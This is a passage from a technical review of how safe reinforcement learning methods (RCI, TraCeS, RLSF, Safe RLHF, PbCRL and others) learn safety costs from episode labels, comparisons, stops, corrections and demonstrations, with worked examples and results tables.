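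The methods would differ more if the rater had accepted the ride. RCI's correction would then be −0.9, making the last step's cost −0.7 and the total 0. This corrects the total but credits whatever the robot happened to do last. In TraCeS the total would stay at 2.303, because the method also assigns costs to new rides that nobody has labelled and so can't include a correction for individual rides.

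RCI estimates the probability that the ride will end in a violation, while TraCeS estimates the probability that one has already happened. A turn into a crowded market immediately raises RCI's estimate, but it doesn't necessarily change TraCeS's, since the robot may not have crowded anyone yet. RCI can therefore assign costs to early warning signs, whereas TraCeS tends to assign them near the moment when the ride crosses its limit, so the cost critic has to connect that moment with earlier decisions.

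### Discounting undoes RCI's equivalence

RCI's costs add up to the original label on every ride. Gelo and colleagues conclude that each policy has the same expected cost as before, so the same policies meet the threshold and the Lagrangian is unchanged for every value of the multiplier. The proof is correct for plain sums. It holds however bad the forecasts are, so it can't show whether the costs land on the right steps. The theorem holds even for a model that always predicts 0, which leaves the whole cost on the last step, and for one that outputs random numbers, which scatters the cost arbitrarily. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that poor predictions can degrade credit assignment, and that the model learns which situations tend to precede violations, not which actions cause them.

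The theorem also adds costs without discounting them, although the paper uses a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 both in its definition of a trajectory's total cost and in its learning algorithm. Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid this problem in their own algorithms by assuming that $\gamma$ is 1.

The equivalence fails otherwise. Suppose, for example, that $\gamma=0.99$ and a policy hits somebody at step 200 on every ride, while the forecast jumps from 0 to 1 at step 100. The discounted cost is $0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$ with the original label and $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$ after redistribution. If the threshold is 0.2, the policy is acceptable under the original label but not under the redistributed costs. The difference is negligible on short rides. For the four-step ride, the discounted totals are 0.970 and 0.979.

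Multiplying each change in the forecast by $\gamma^{T-t}$ would restore the equivalence, but it would also weaken the early costs again. In practice the mismatch may be useful, because it gives the policy a stronger incentive to avoid distant harm. However, two policies that cause the same harm at the same time can have different costs, depending on how early the model predicts the harm.

Another problem with RCI is that its forecast depends on the whole ride so far, but the policy learner treats the cost as a function of the current state and action. If a turn into the market raises the forecast to 0.7, it costs 0.6 when the forecast was 0.1 beforehand, but only 0.1 when it was already 0.6. The critic averages over such cases. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that an optimal redistribution generally depends on more than the current step, so the problem isn't limited to one implementation.

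### How strict the TraCeS limit is

The designer using TraCeS wants the average of $P_T$ over rides to be at least $q$. The algorithm instead requires the average of $\log P_T$ to be at least $\log q$, because logarithms turn the product into a sum of costs. Jensen's inequality says that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

$$\log\mathbb{E}[P_T]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\log P_T]=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]$$

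Any policy that meets the second requirement therefore also meets the first, but a policy can meet the first and fail the second. Suppose ten out of 100 trajectories score 0.1 and the rest score almost 1. The average score is 0.91, which satisfies $q=0.9$. The average logarithm is $0.1\times\ln 0.1\approx-0.230$, well below $\ln 0.9\approx-0.105$, so the policy fails the second requirement. To meet it, at most four trajectories in 100 could score 0.1, or at most two if bad trajectories scored 0.01. The second requirement thus becomes stricter as the model becomes more confident and scores bad trajectories closer to 0, even if the true share of bad trajectories stays the same.

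Low and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks during training because the scores vary less from ride to ride. That should happen if the policy nearly stops violating its limit. It won't happen if the policy settles at the permitted violation rate of 10 per cent and the model becomes accurate, because the scores then split into values near 0 and values near 1. Low and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap, which they concede is loose for long rides, and point out that the gap is at least in the cautious direction.

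Discounting can instead make the test too lenient. Low and colleagues switch to discounted totals for continuing tasks, and their experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a policy breaks its limit at step 500 of every ride, and that step has the maximum cost of 7 while all others have zero cost. The discounted total is $7\times0.99^{500}\approx 0.046$, which is below the threshold of 0.105, so the policy would pass even though it fails on every ride. The guarantee from Jensen's inequality covers only undiscounted totals.

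Since these effects partly offset each other, only experiments can show how strict TraCeS is in practice. Low and colleagues tried different values of $q$ on four tasks with a true cost limit of 25. Values of 0.99 and 0.9 kept the mean cost below 25 on all four, and 0.8 did so on all but one, where the mean was 26.7. At 0.5 the mean cost exceeded 25 on every task, reaching 49 on one. The value of $q$ matters, but because Low and colleagues report mean costs, these results don't show whether the policies met the share that $q$ specifies. A policy whose costs are 20 on half its rides and 28 on the other half has a mean of 24, yet only half its rides are acceptable.

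### Results with whole-episode labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 benchmark tasks, with six training runs per task. In seven of the tasks, the agent had to keep its position or speed within a limit, with a cost threshold of zero, and the evaluator gave one label for an entire episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the other four, the Goal and Push tasks, the agent had to avoid obstacles, and the evaluator labeled every step. Three highway scenarios in a simulator called Driver also used a label for every step. The tasks with step labels test whether RLSF can learn a cost function and a safe policy, but not whether it can find the bad step in a long trajectory.

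RLSF's average return over runs was compared with the return from the best single run of a Lagrangian agent that saw the true cost, which is a demanding standard. RLSF reached about 80 per cent of that standard in seven of the 11 tasks. Two of those seven were Goal tasks with step-level labels. Among the tasks with whole-episode labels, RLSF reached 94 per cent for a two-legged walker and 65 per cent for a car driving in circles.

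Violations were rare but still occurred. The circling car crossed its boundary on 0.5 per cent of steps, and a simpler point-shaped robot did so on 1.9 per cent, which is nine or ten steps per episode. Two alternatives that learn by imitating good trajectories and avoiding bad ones did much worse, although they received a label for every trajectory. On a running robot with a speed limit, one broke the limit on 59 per cent of steps, and the other never broke it but earned only an eighth of RLSF's return.

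These results show that RLSF can learn from a single verdict per trajectory when the unsafe condition is visible in the current state. Speeding is unsafe wherever it happens, and the agent often speeds for many steps. Brief collisions are harder to learn from. In a Goal task, longer segments made the learned cost far too high, and performance fell sharply.

### Results with checkpoints along the ride

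TraCeS's results look stronger, but most of them rely on finer labels. Low and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks with a hidden cost limit of 25, using eight training runs per task and 100 evaluation episodes per run. The table shows mean reward and mean cost on the eight tasks where they also ran RLSF. The fourth column shows a baseline they built themselves, which learns a cost and a threshold separately.

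| Task | True cost known (reward / cost) | RLSF (reward / cost) | Separate cost and threshold (reward / cost) | TraCeS (reward / cost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
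| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS kept its mean cost below 25 on all eight tasks and on the four others, a better result than the standard Lagrangian agent achieved with the true cost. It earned more reward than RLSF on six of the eight, though the difference on Hopper is small. RLSF often left most of the permitted cost unused, as expected from a cost model that tends to overestimate. The baseline with a separate cost and threshold was unreliable. Low and colleagues suggest that the labels don't determine either quantity, since raising the threshold and the total cost by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

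The comparison with RLSF isn't entirely fair, because RLSF assumes that a segment labelled acceptable contains no unsafe steps. Low and colleagues state that they used the same labelling strategy for both methods. Their labels mark a trajectory as acceptable while its total cost is below the limit of 25, so an acceptable segment may contain many unsafe steps.

These runs also used more than one verdict per episode. On these eight tasks, the evaluator labelled the episode so far every 20 steps, or 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. On the other four, it did so every 5 steps. The cost model had also trained on a labelled offline data set before the policy began to learn. This offline training seems to have helped, but not to have been essential. Without it, mean cost stayed below 25 on all four tasks tested, though HalfCheetah's reward fell from 2,373 to 1,935.

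Removing the checkpoints hurt performance more. With 5,000 episodes and only a final label on each, TraCeS met the limit on Ant (mean cost 16.6) and CarRun (6.2), but not on AntRun (26.6) or HalfCheetah (50.8). HalfCheetah's costs also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 51.6.

With checkpoints, the surrogate cost usually peaked near the step where the true total passed 25. A peak there correctly marks the violation, but it reflects only one way to assign blame. If a ride has 26 equally bad steps, the one that crosses the limit receives much of the cost, and the earlier ones may receive little. An agent trained on these costs has little reason to stay far below the limit. This may help explain why TraCeS finished just under 25 on several tasks, including 24.1 on Walker2d and 24.7 on one of the four other tasks.

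### Results with halted rides

RCI's labels are stop-feedback, which, unlike a plain verdict, also marks when the violation happened. Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 episodes of highway driving and 5,000 of a robot arm reaching for a target near a hazard, using policies that pursued reward and ignored safety. They then compared RCI with an agent that ignored cost, one that used the raw final label, and one that used a classifier to predict unsafe trajectories and stopping points.

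The paper reports a roughly fivefold fall in violation rates but gives no table of the rates themselves. On the highway data, the fall held whether the recordings came from trained drivers, random actions or a mixture of both. A statistical test found no significant loss of reward compared with the agent that ignored cost ($p=0.35$), but with so few runs it could easily have missed a moderate loss. Gelo and colleagues describe training three policies for each setting, while the charts of the main results show averages over five runs.

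Their choice of the lowest-violation policy matters more. For each method, they chose among policies trained with five cost thresholds. They used true safety labels for the final evaluation but do not say which labels they used to choose the policy. If they also used true labels from new episodes for that choice, the method had access to safety information that a purely offline learner would lack, and collecting it would have meant letting the rejected policies drive. A method whose policies vary widely also gains more from picking the best one.

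The thresholds are also unclear. Gelo and colleagues set them at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the trajectory costs in the data. If every trajectory costs either 0 or 1, each of those percentiles is also 0 or 1, and a threshold of 1 allows every trajectory. But their policies became more cautious as the threshold fell, so the paper presumably used another measure of cost, such as a discounted or predicted total. The fivefold figure is encouraging evidence that spreading out a stop label helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

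### Reusing a cost model on another robot

A learned cost would be more useful if it could train more than one agent. Chirra and colleagues tested this by learning a cost model with Point, a simple simulated robot, and using it to train Doggo, a four-legged one that is much harder to control. The cost model received only sensor readings about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles and boundaries, and not the robot's own speed or acceleration, which would mean something different on another robot. Doggo then learned each task from scratch, with the cost model fixed and no further labels.

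| Task | Measure | Doggo with true cost | Doggo with transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Return | 2.69 | 2.00 |
| Circle | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (threshold 40) | Return | 1.45 | 1.20 |
| Goal (threshold 40) | Cost | 40.9 | 37.3 |

With the transferred cost, Doggo earned about three-quarters of the return in Circle and just over four-fifths in Goal, and its violations were lower in both. Each setting had only three runs, so the differences in Goal are well within the noise. The Circle cost came from whole-episode labels and the Goal cost from step-level ones, so the Circle result suggests that a cost model can transfer even when its labels are coarse.

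Ray and colleagues had conjectured that learned costs would carry over to new tasks. This experiment changed the robot's body but kept the task the same, so it supports a narrower claim. The designer also had to know in advance which sensor readings to leave out. A speed limit, for example, could not have transferred this way, because the cost model had no access to speed.

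## What can replace a direct cost label?

Every method so far has started with an evaluator who judges all or part of a ride against the safety limit. People can also give evidence about safety by picking the safer of two rides, stopping the robot, pushing it away from danger, or driving the route themselves. Each kind of evidence leaves part of the cost undetermined, so the learner needs an assumption or an extra label to determine the rest.

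### A ranking has no zero point

Most methods that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each trajectory $\tau$ an estimated total cost $\hat C(\tau)$ and predicts how often an evaluator will judge one trajectory safer than another:

$$P(\tau_1\text{ judged safer than }\tau_2)=\sigma\big(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

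Suppose three delivery rides have costs of 1, 2 and 4. The model predicts that the evaluator will prefer the first ride to the second 73 per cent of the time, and the second to the third 88 per cent of the time. Costs of 11, 12 and 14 give the same predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between costs. With a threshold of 3, two rides are acceptable under the first set of costs and none under the second, and more comparisons cannot show which set is right.

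Even the differences in cost are less certain than they look, because the model infers them from how inconsistently the evaluator ranks the rides. A difference of 1 means that the evaluator prefers the more dangerous ride 27 per cent of the time. If the evaluator always gives the same ranking, the fit keeps improving as the estimated costs move further apart, so the data determine only their order.

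### Safety labels as an anchor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost constraint to this process. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, because a single ranking would have forced them to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. For example, if a prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a full answer is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal.

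The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model $C$, which gives each response $y$ one number. Let $y^+$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y^-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a response labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled harmless. The loss for the pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(C(y^+)-C(y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^+C(y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^-C(y^-)\big)$$

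The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the predicted costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. A harmful response adds 0.13 to the loss if its predicted cost is 2, and 2.13 if its predicted cost is −2. Dai and colleagues interpret each safety label as a comparison with an imaginary response that has a cost of 0, on the boundary between harmful and harmless. This response supplies the missing zero point without anyone having to write it.

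Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method to constrain the average cost of responses, with an adjustable safety margin. Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this. They ran three rounds of labelling and training on Alpaca-7B, a small language model that produced both harmless and harmful responses. From the second round, researchers also attacked the model and added the prompts that succeeded. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later data set, keeps the separate rankings and the same signed safety labels.

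Constraining the average cost lets safe responses offset harmful ones, a drawback that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls "safety compensation". If nine responses have a cost of −1 and one harmful response has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the policy passes. This can happen in Safe RLHF because its costs can be negative. With costs of 0 and 1, a safe step adds nothing, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. Counting only the positive part of each cost would also prevent offsetting, but it would make the constraint much stricter.

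### Correct labels, wrong average

A cost model can also classify and rank every trajectory correctly and still be wrong about whether the policy meets its cost limit. Suppose nine rides have a true cost of 10 each, one has a true cost of 150, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 24, so the policy breaks the limit. A learned model might assign a cost of −1 to each of the nine rides and 3 to the bad one, with 0 as the limit. It classifies and ranks all ten rides correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the policy appears to meet the limit.

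Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that this error is common in safe reinforcement learning. One collision often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs, while the Bradley–Terry model tends to produce a roughly symmetric spread of costs. Their method, PbCRL, uses comparisons and safety labels like those in Safe RLHF but adds what they call a dead zone. For an unsafe trajectory, the loss changes from $-\log\sigma(\hat C)$ to $-\log\sigma(\hat C-\delta)$, with $\delta>0$, so the predicted cost must be $\delta$ higher to achieve the same loss. With $\delta=1$ and a predicted cost of 0, the gradient that raises the prediction grows from 0.5 to 0.73.

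Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of unsafe trajectories, but this doesn't guarantee that the increase is the right size. In the example, the bad ride would need a learned cost above 9 for the average to exceed 0, and no label records how bad that ride was. PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ during policy training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe trajectories with the share that evaluators report. In the example both shares are 10 per cent, so the adjustment would not change $\delta$.

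The experimental results are better than this example suggests. Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, with an agent given the true cost, and with a version of Safe RLHF's cost learning adapted to robots. The table gives mean reward and mean true cost over five runs.

| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | Safe RLHF's cost learning | RLSF | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.82 | 2,494 / 5.58 | 2,084 / 3.26 | 2,367 / 4.66 |
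| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.88 | 2,807 / 4.91 | 2,415 / 3.66 | 2,659 / 4.62 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.03 | 5,948 / 5.89 | 4,816 / 4.05 | 5,247 / 4.85 |
| Goal (20) | 23.50 / 20.70 | 24.26 / 26.97 | 5.78 / 8.20 | 23.41 / 18.50 |
| Push (35) | 4.77 / 36.17 | 4.09 / 41.85 | 1.07 / 20.05 | 3.20 / 34.86 |
| Button (40) | 8.96 / 38.25 | 9.01 / 50.78 | −2.01 / 4.26 | 8.73 / 37.51 |

PbCRL's mean cost was within the limit on all six tasks. The adapted Safe RLHF model exceeded the limit on five, including the three navigation tasks (Goal, Push and Button), where it was 20 to 35 per cent over. On the three running tasks, the differences between these two methods are within the variation between runs. RLSF was again too cautious, and its reward on Button was negative.

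Two other parts of PbCRL helped. One is a loss term that encourages variation in the predicted costs. Without it, the final reward on Goal fell from 23.4 to 20.7. The other is a small number of new labels added during policy training. When the cost model was trained only on earlier data, the cost on Goal reached 22.7, above the limit of 20.

The size of the dead zone is harder to choose in practice. Li and colleagues tried four values for the initial training, and $\delta=1$ brought the learned costs closest to the true distribution, but a designer can't make that comparison without seeing the true costs. Li and colleagues also assume that evaluators make no mistakes.

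A preliminary test with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, also suggests that PbCRL improves safety. An automated judge gave PbCRL a win rate of 82.1 per cent for harmlessness, against 76.5 per cent for Safe RLHF, with helpfulness about equal. The average predicted costs were nearly the same, at −3.03 for PbCRL and −2.97 for Safe RLHF, so most of the evidence for an improvement comes from that one judge.

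### Stops that anticipate harm

RCI treats a halt as a label on an unsafe step, but a human supervisor often acts before anything has gone wrong. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this foresight. The probability that the supervisor stops the agent in state $s$ depends on the cost they expect if it carries on with its policy $\pi$:

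$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi)=1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]\Big)$$

A supervisor with a larger $\alpha$ is more willing to stop the robot, and one with a $\gamma$ closer to 1 looks further ahead. Suppose the robot is heading for a single collision with a cost of 1, and $\alpha=1$. A supervisor with $\gamma=0.8$ has a 63 per cent chance of stopping it at the moment of impact, 28 per cent five steps before impact and 1 per cent twenty steps before. With $\gamma=0.98$, the chance twenty steps before impact is 49 per cent.

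An early stop may therefore mean that the danger is severe or that the supervisor is nervous. Doubling every cost and halving $\alpha$ leaves all the stop probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine the scale of the cost unless the designer fixes $\alpha$. The choice of $\alpha$ matters because Poletti and colleagues subtract the learned cost directly from the reward, with no threshold or multiplier to correct a cost that is too small. Stops also depend on the robot's policy, since a supervisor may stop a reckless robot where they would let a careful one continue.

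The learner represents the cost as a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and it estimates the weights from both stops and uninterrupted trajectories. Poletti and colleagues tested this method on a simulated robot with one goal and five fixed hazards. After 100 interactions with a simulated supervisor, each with ten pieces of feedback, the robot earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without safety feedback. A safety constraint should not normally raise reward, so the unconstrained agents probably had trouble with the task. The simulated supervisor followed the formula that the learner assumed, which made the cost easier to infer.

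To test whether people stop a robot when the formula predicts they will, Poletti and colleagues showed nine videos to 100 volunteers and asked whether and when they would stop the robot. They present stopping times for four of the videos, and in three of these the median human time was close to the formula's prediction for at least one of several values of $\gamma$. This is a lenient test because a different value may fit each video, but a learner has to settle on a description of its supervisor before it can interpret any stop.

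### Corrections that give only a direction

A supervisor can also steer the robot away from danger without ending the ride. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, learn a constraint from commands such as "left" or "right" and ignore how hard the person pushes. Their robot uses model predictive control: it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It accepts a plan $\xi$ only if

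$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

The features $\phi$ might measure speed or closeness to people, and the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The first feature's weight is fixed at 1, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change which plans are allowed.

Xie and colleagues assume that a person's correction points towards greater safety. If the person pushes the robot left, the method discards the constraint weights under which moving left would not make the robot safer, and the robot continues at once under the updated constraint. The method aims to find a set of weights that the person would accept, rather than one exact value.

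This is why a finite number of corrections can be enough. Suppose the acceptable weights fill a thousandth of the initial range, and each accurate correction removes at least half of what remains without removing any acceptable weights. The person will then give at most nine corrections, because a tenth would leave less than a thousandth of the range. Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound of this kind for their method. The method can also detect and report when no weights in the range can express the person's constraint. In user studies with two simulated games and a robot arm that poured water while moving, tens of corrections were enough.

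The guarantee covers the number of corrections but not the time a person spends watching. It also depends on a model of how the robot moves and on features that capture what the person cares about. A push in the wrong direction could make the method discard the right weights, and people can also mistime their corrections, as in the late takeovers that Zhu and colleagues studied. Xie and colleagues assume that people usually correct the robot while it is still safe. If it leaves the safe region, the person has to use an emergency stop.

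### Do comparisons reveal more than stops?

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares types of feedback by how many possible objectives each one rules out. The paper studies rewards rather than safety costs, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher makes no mistakes. Each piece of feedback then rules out every set of weights that would rank the worse trajectory above the better one.

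With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave a strictly smaller set of possible weights than emergency stops, corrections or demonstrations do. A stop shows only that staying put was better than continuing on the same path, so it involves only the features along that path. A comparison can involve any two trajectories, including ones with different starting points.

The ranking of feedback types changes when feedback is limited. With five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most, because each one implies that many alternative actions were no better. Comparisons came next, then corrections, then stops. But in another grid world, which contained lava, randomly chosen stops led to better policies than randomly chosen comparisons. Stops happened mostly at the edge of the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether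 they touched it.

The lava result is more relevant to rare harm than the theorem about unlimited data. If one delivery ride in 1,000 is unsafe, only about one random pair in 500 contains an unsafe ride. The other comparisons may teach the model about small differences between safe rides, but they contain no examples of the harm. The theorem also doesn't cover safety thresholds. The missing zero point doesn't matter for a reward, because a reward only has to rank behaviour correctly.

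Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the objective ambiguous. If a robot has only driven on dry pavement, no amount of feedback will show how much a skid on ice matters. Their algorithm therefore first chooses informative environments, then chooses which feedback to request in each. In the lava world, it needed an average of 12 environments to teach with stops and 7.5 with comparisons.

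### What an expert's detour reveals

Demonstrations can reveal a constraint when an expert gives up reward to satisfy it. Suppose the route through a market earns the delivery robot a reward of 10, but an experienced operator drives it around the market for a reward of 8. If the operator wants as much reward as safety allows, something on the market route must break a safety constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this inference to search for a cost function, given a known reward, under which the expert's policy earns the most reward of any permitted policy.

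*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) describes all the costs that could explain an expert's behaviour. If the expert avoids an action that would have increased the reward, that action must have a higher expected cost than the expert's choice. If the avoided action would not have increased the reward, the expert had no reason to take it, so the method does not treat it as a violation. When the constraint forbids any cost, the cost of a forbidden action can be any positive multiple of the reward it would have gained.

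Many constraints therefore fit the same demonstrations. The operator may be avoiding the crowd, the cobbles or the whole market square. Suppose there is also a canal path with a reward of 6 and a dangerous flight of steps. The operator would avoid this path anyway because it is slow, so the robot cannot learn from the demonstrations that the steps are dangerous. If roadworks later reduce the reward of the usual detour to 5, the canal path becomes the best route that the learned constraint allows, and the robot will take it.

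When the constraint allows some cost, the expert's choices also tell us something about the threshold. Yue and colleagues prove that if a different action would have earned more reward, the expert must already be using the whole permitted cost. This holds only if the expert makes the best possible trade-off. If an operator takes a longer route out of habit, the robot will learn a constraint that does not exist.

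Yue and colleagues developed two algorithms to collect the data for this inference. BEAR sends the agent to states where the cost estimate may have a large error. Halving the bound on that error for an action takes about four times as many samples of that action. PCSE considers only policies that might still be optimal, and it used the fewest samples of the six strategies they tested on four grid worlds. In two of those worlds, the learned constraints never fully matched the true ones because some forbidden squares had no effect on the expert's best route. The theory assumes that the agent can observe an expert's action in every state it visits, so the expert must provide much more than a few recordings.

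### Staying close to the demonstrations

The ambiguity matters less if the agent does not try to identify the constraint. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) trains an agent to prefer states that resemble those in the demonstrations. The algorithm, SafeQIL, estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state came from a demonstration. The agent receives mostly the task reward in familiar states and mostly the penalty $\log\phi(s)$ in unfamiliar ones. This penalty is −0.1 when $\phi$ is 0.9 and −4.6 when it is 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than a matched demonstrated step.

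Some earlier methods multiply the probabilities that each step is safe, so one unfamiliar step can make a whole trajectory look unsafe. SafeQIL scores steps separately, and the agent can recover by returning to familiar states. Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated robot tasks, all with zero cost. The table compares SafeQIL's mean reward and cost over three runs with those of VICRL, an earlier method that infers constraints.

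| Task | No constraint | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 11.39 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 24.28 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | 19.49 / 299.27 | −14.12 / 34.65 | −3.81 / 70.11 | 14.11 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | 1.50 / 245.36 | −9.05 / 55.80 | −0.62 / 57.20 | 7.46 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30 to 92 per cent compared with the unconstrained agent, but it was still far less safe than the people it learned from. On CarButton1 and CarPush2 it lowered cost but performed the task very poorly, with negative reward. VICRL was clearly better on PointCircle2, where the only constraint is a boundary. The demonstrators never violated a constraint, so their recordings show a safe way to do each task but not how much cost would have been acceptable.

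Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. They consider interactive feedback much easier to give, because the evaluator does not have to be good at the task. The table compares the substitutes for a direct cost label.

| Feedback | Effort per item | What it reveals | What the learner must assume |
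|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Review two rides and choose the safer | The order of their total costs | Where the safety limit lies |
| Comparison with safety labels | Review two rides, rank them and judge each | Their order and which side of the limit each is on | How far the unsafe rides exceed the limit |
| Stop | Watch the ride and halt it if necessary | That continuing looked dangerous | How cautious the supervisor is and what they expected the robot to do |
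| Directional correction | Watch the ride and steer when necessary | A safer direction at that moment | How the robot moves, which features matter, and that the person steers the right way |
| Demonstration | Perform the whole task safely | One acceptable way to do it, and which better-rewarded actions the expert avoided | That the expert earns as much reward as the constraint allows |

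## Which behaviour should the evaluator be asked to judge?

A learner can save labels by choosing which behaviour the evaluator sees, whatever form the feedback takes. An agent in training produces far more behaviour than anyone can judge. In the experiments by Chirra and colleagues, policies generated on the order of 10,000 trajectories per run. In the tasks with whole-episode labels, the evaluator judged about 650 to 4,200 of them.

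### Ten labels or two thousand

Suppose the delivery robot can pass pedestrians at any speed from 0 to 4 metres per second, and passing becomes unsafe above some unknown speed. The learner must locate that threshold to within a thousandth of the range. The rater first judges a pass at 2 metres per second. If the rater calls it unsafe, the threshold is below 2, and the rater next judges a pass at 1 metre per second. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width.

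Choosing speeds at random works much worse, because only the fastest speed labelled safe and the slowest labelled unsafe matter. After $n$ random labels, the gap between those two speeds is on average about $2/n$ of the range. Shrinking it to a thousandth of the range takes about 2,000 labels, nearly all of which could have been predicted from earlier ones.

This saving depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the learner knows there is a single boundary. If the danger were confined to a narrow band of speeds, a thousandth of the range wide, answers outside the band would not help to locate it, and the learner would need about 1,000 evenly spaced labels to be sure of finding it. The second is that the rater is right every time. With a 5 per cent error rate, ten answers are all correct only 60 per cent of the time, and one early mistake discards the half that contains the boundary.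 Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of getting all ten right to 99 per cent, but requires 50 labels.

The learner must also be able to choose any query and see each answer before choosing the next. If it had to choose all ten speeds in advance, the best it could do would be to space them evenly, which narrows the boundary to one part in 11. RLSF and TraCeS fall between these extremes because they choose a batch of trajectories after each round of training, but only from those the current policy produced.

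### Where the cost model is unsure

The closest equivalent of halving is to ask about behaviour for which the cost model's prediction is near a coin flip. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a step is safe, the entropy of the prediction, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.47 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.08 when $p$ is 0.99. Chirra and colleagues tested a rule that ranks trajectories by the average entropy of their steps and sends the highest-ranked ones to the evaluator.

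Averaging can hide a brief danger. If one step of a 1,000-step ride has a $p$ of 0.5 and the rest have 0.999, the ride's average entropy is 0.012. A ride with a $p$ of 0.99 at every step averages 0.081, so it ranks higher even though none of its steps looks seriously doubtful.

Entropy also depends only on the model's predictions, not on how much evidence supports them. If a model trained on collision-free rides predicts near-certain safety everywhere, its entropy is close to zero even where a label would help most, so the learner never requests the labels that would expose the error.

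The opposite error is to keep requesting labels that cannot help. In RLSF, a harmless manoeuvre that is equally common in accepted and rejected rides gets a $p$ of 0.5, where entropy is highest, and more whole-ride labels will not change this.

Ensembles are meant to distinguish ambiguous cases from those the models have not yet learned. The designer trains several cost models on the same labels from different random starting points, then asks the evaluator about behaviour on which the models disagree. If five models all predict 0.5, the case is probably ambiguous. If they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, there are not yet enough labels to determine the answer. The entropy of the average prediction cannot distinguish these cases, because the average is 0.5 in both. SABRE's region of disagreement is a stricter form of the same idea, because it covers every rule that fits the labels, not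 just the few that training produced.

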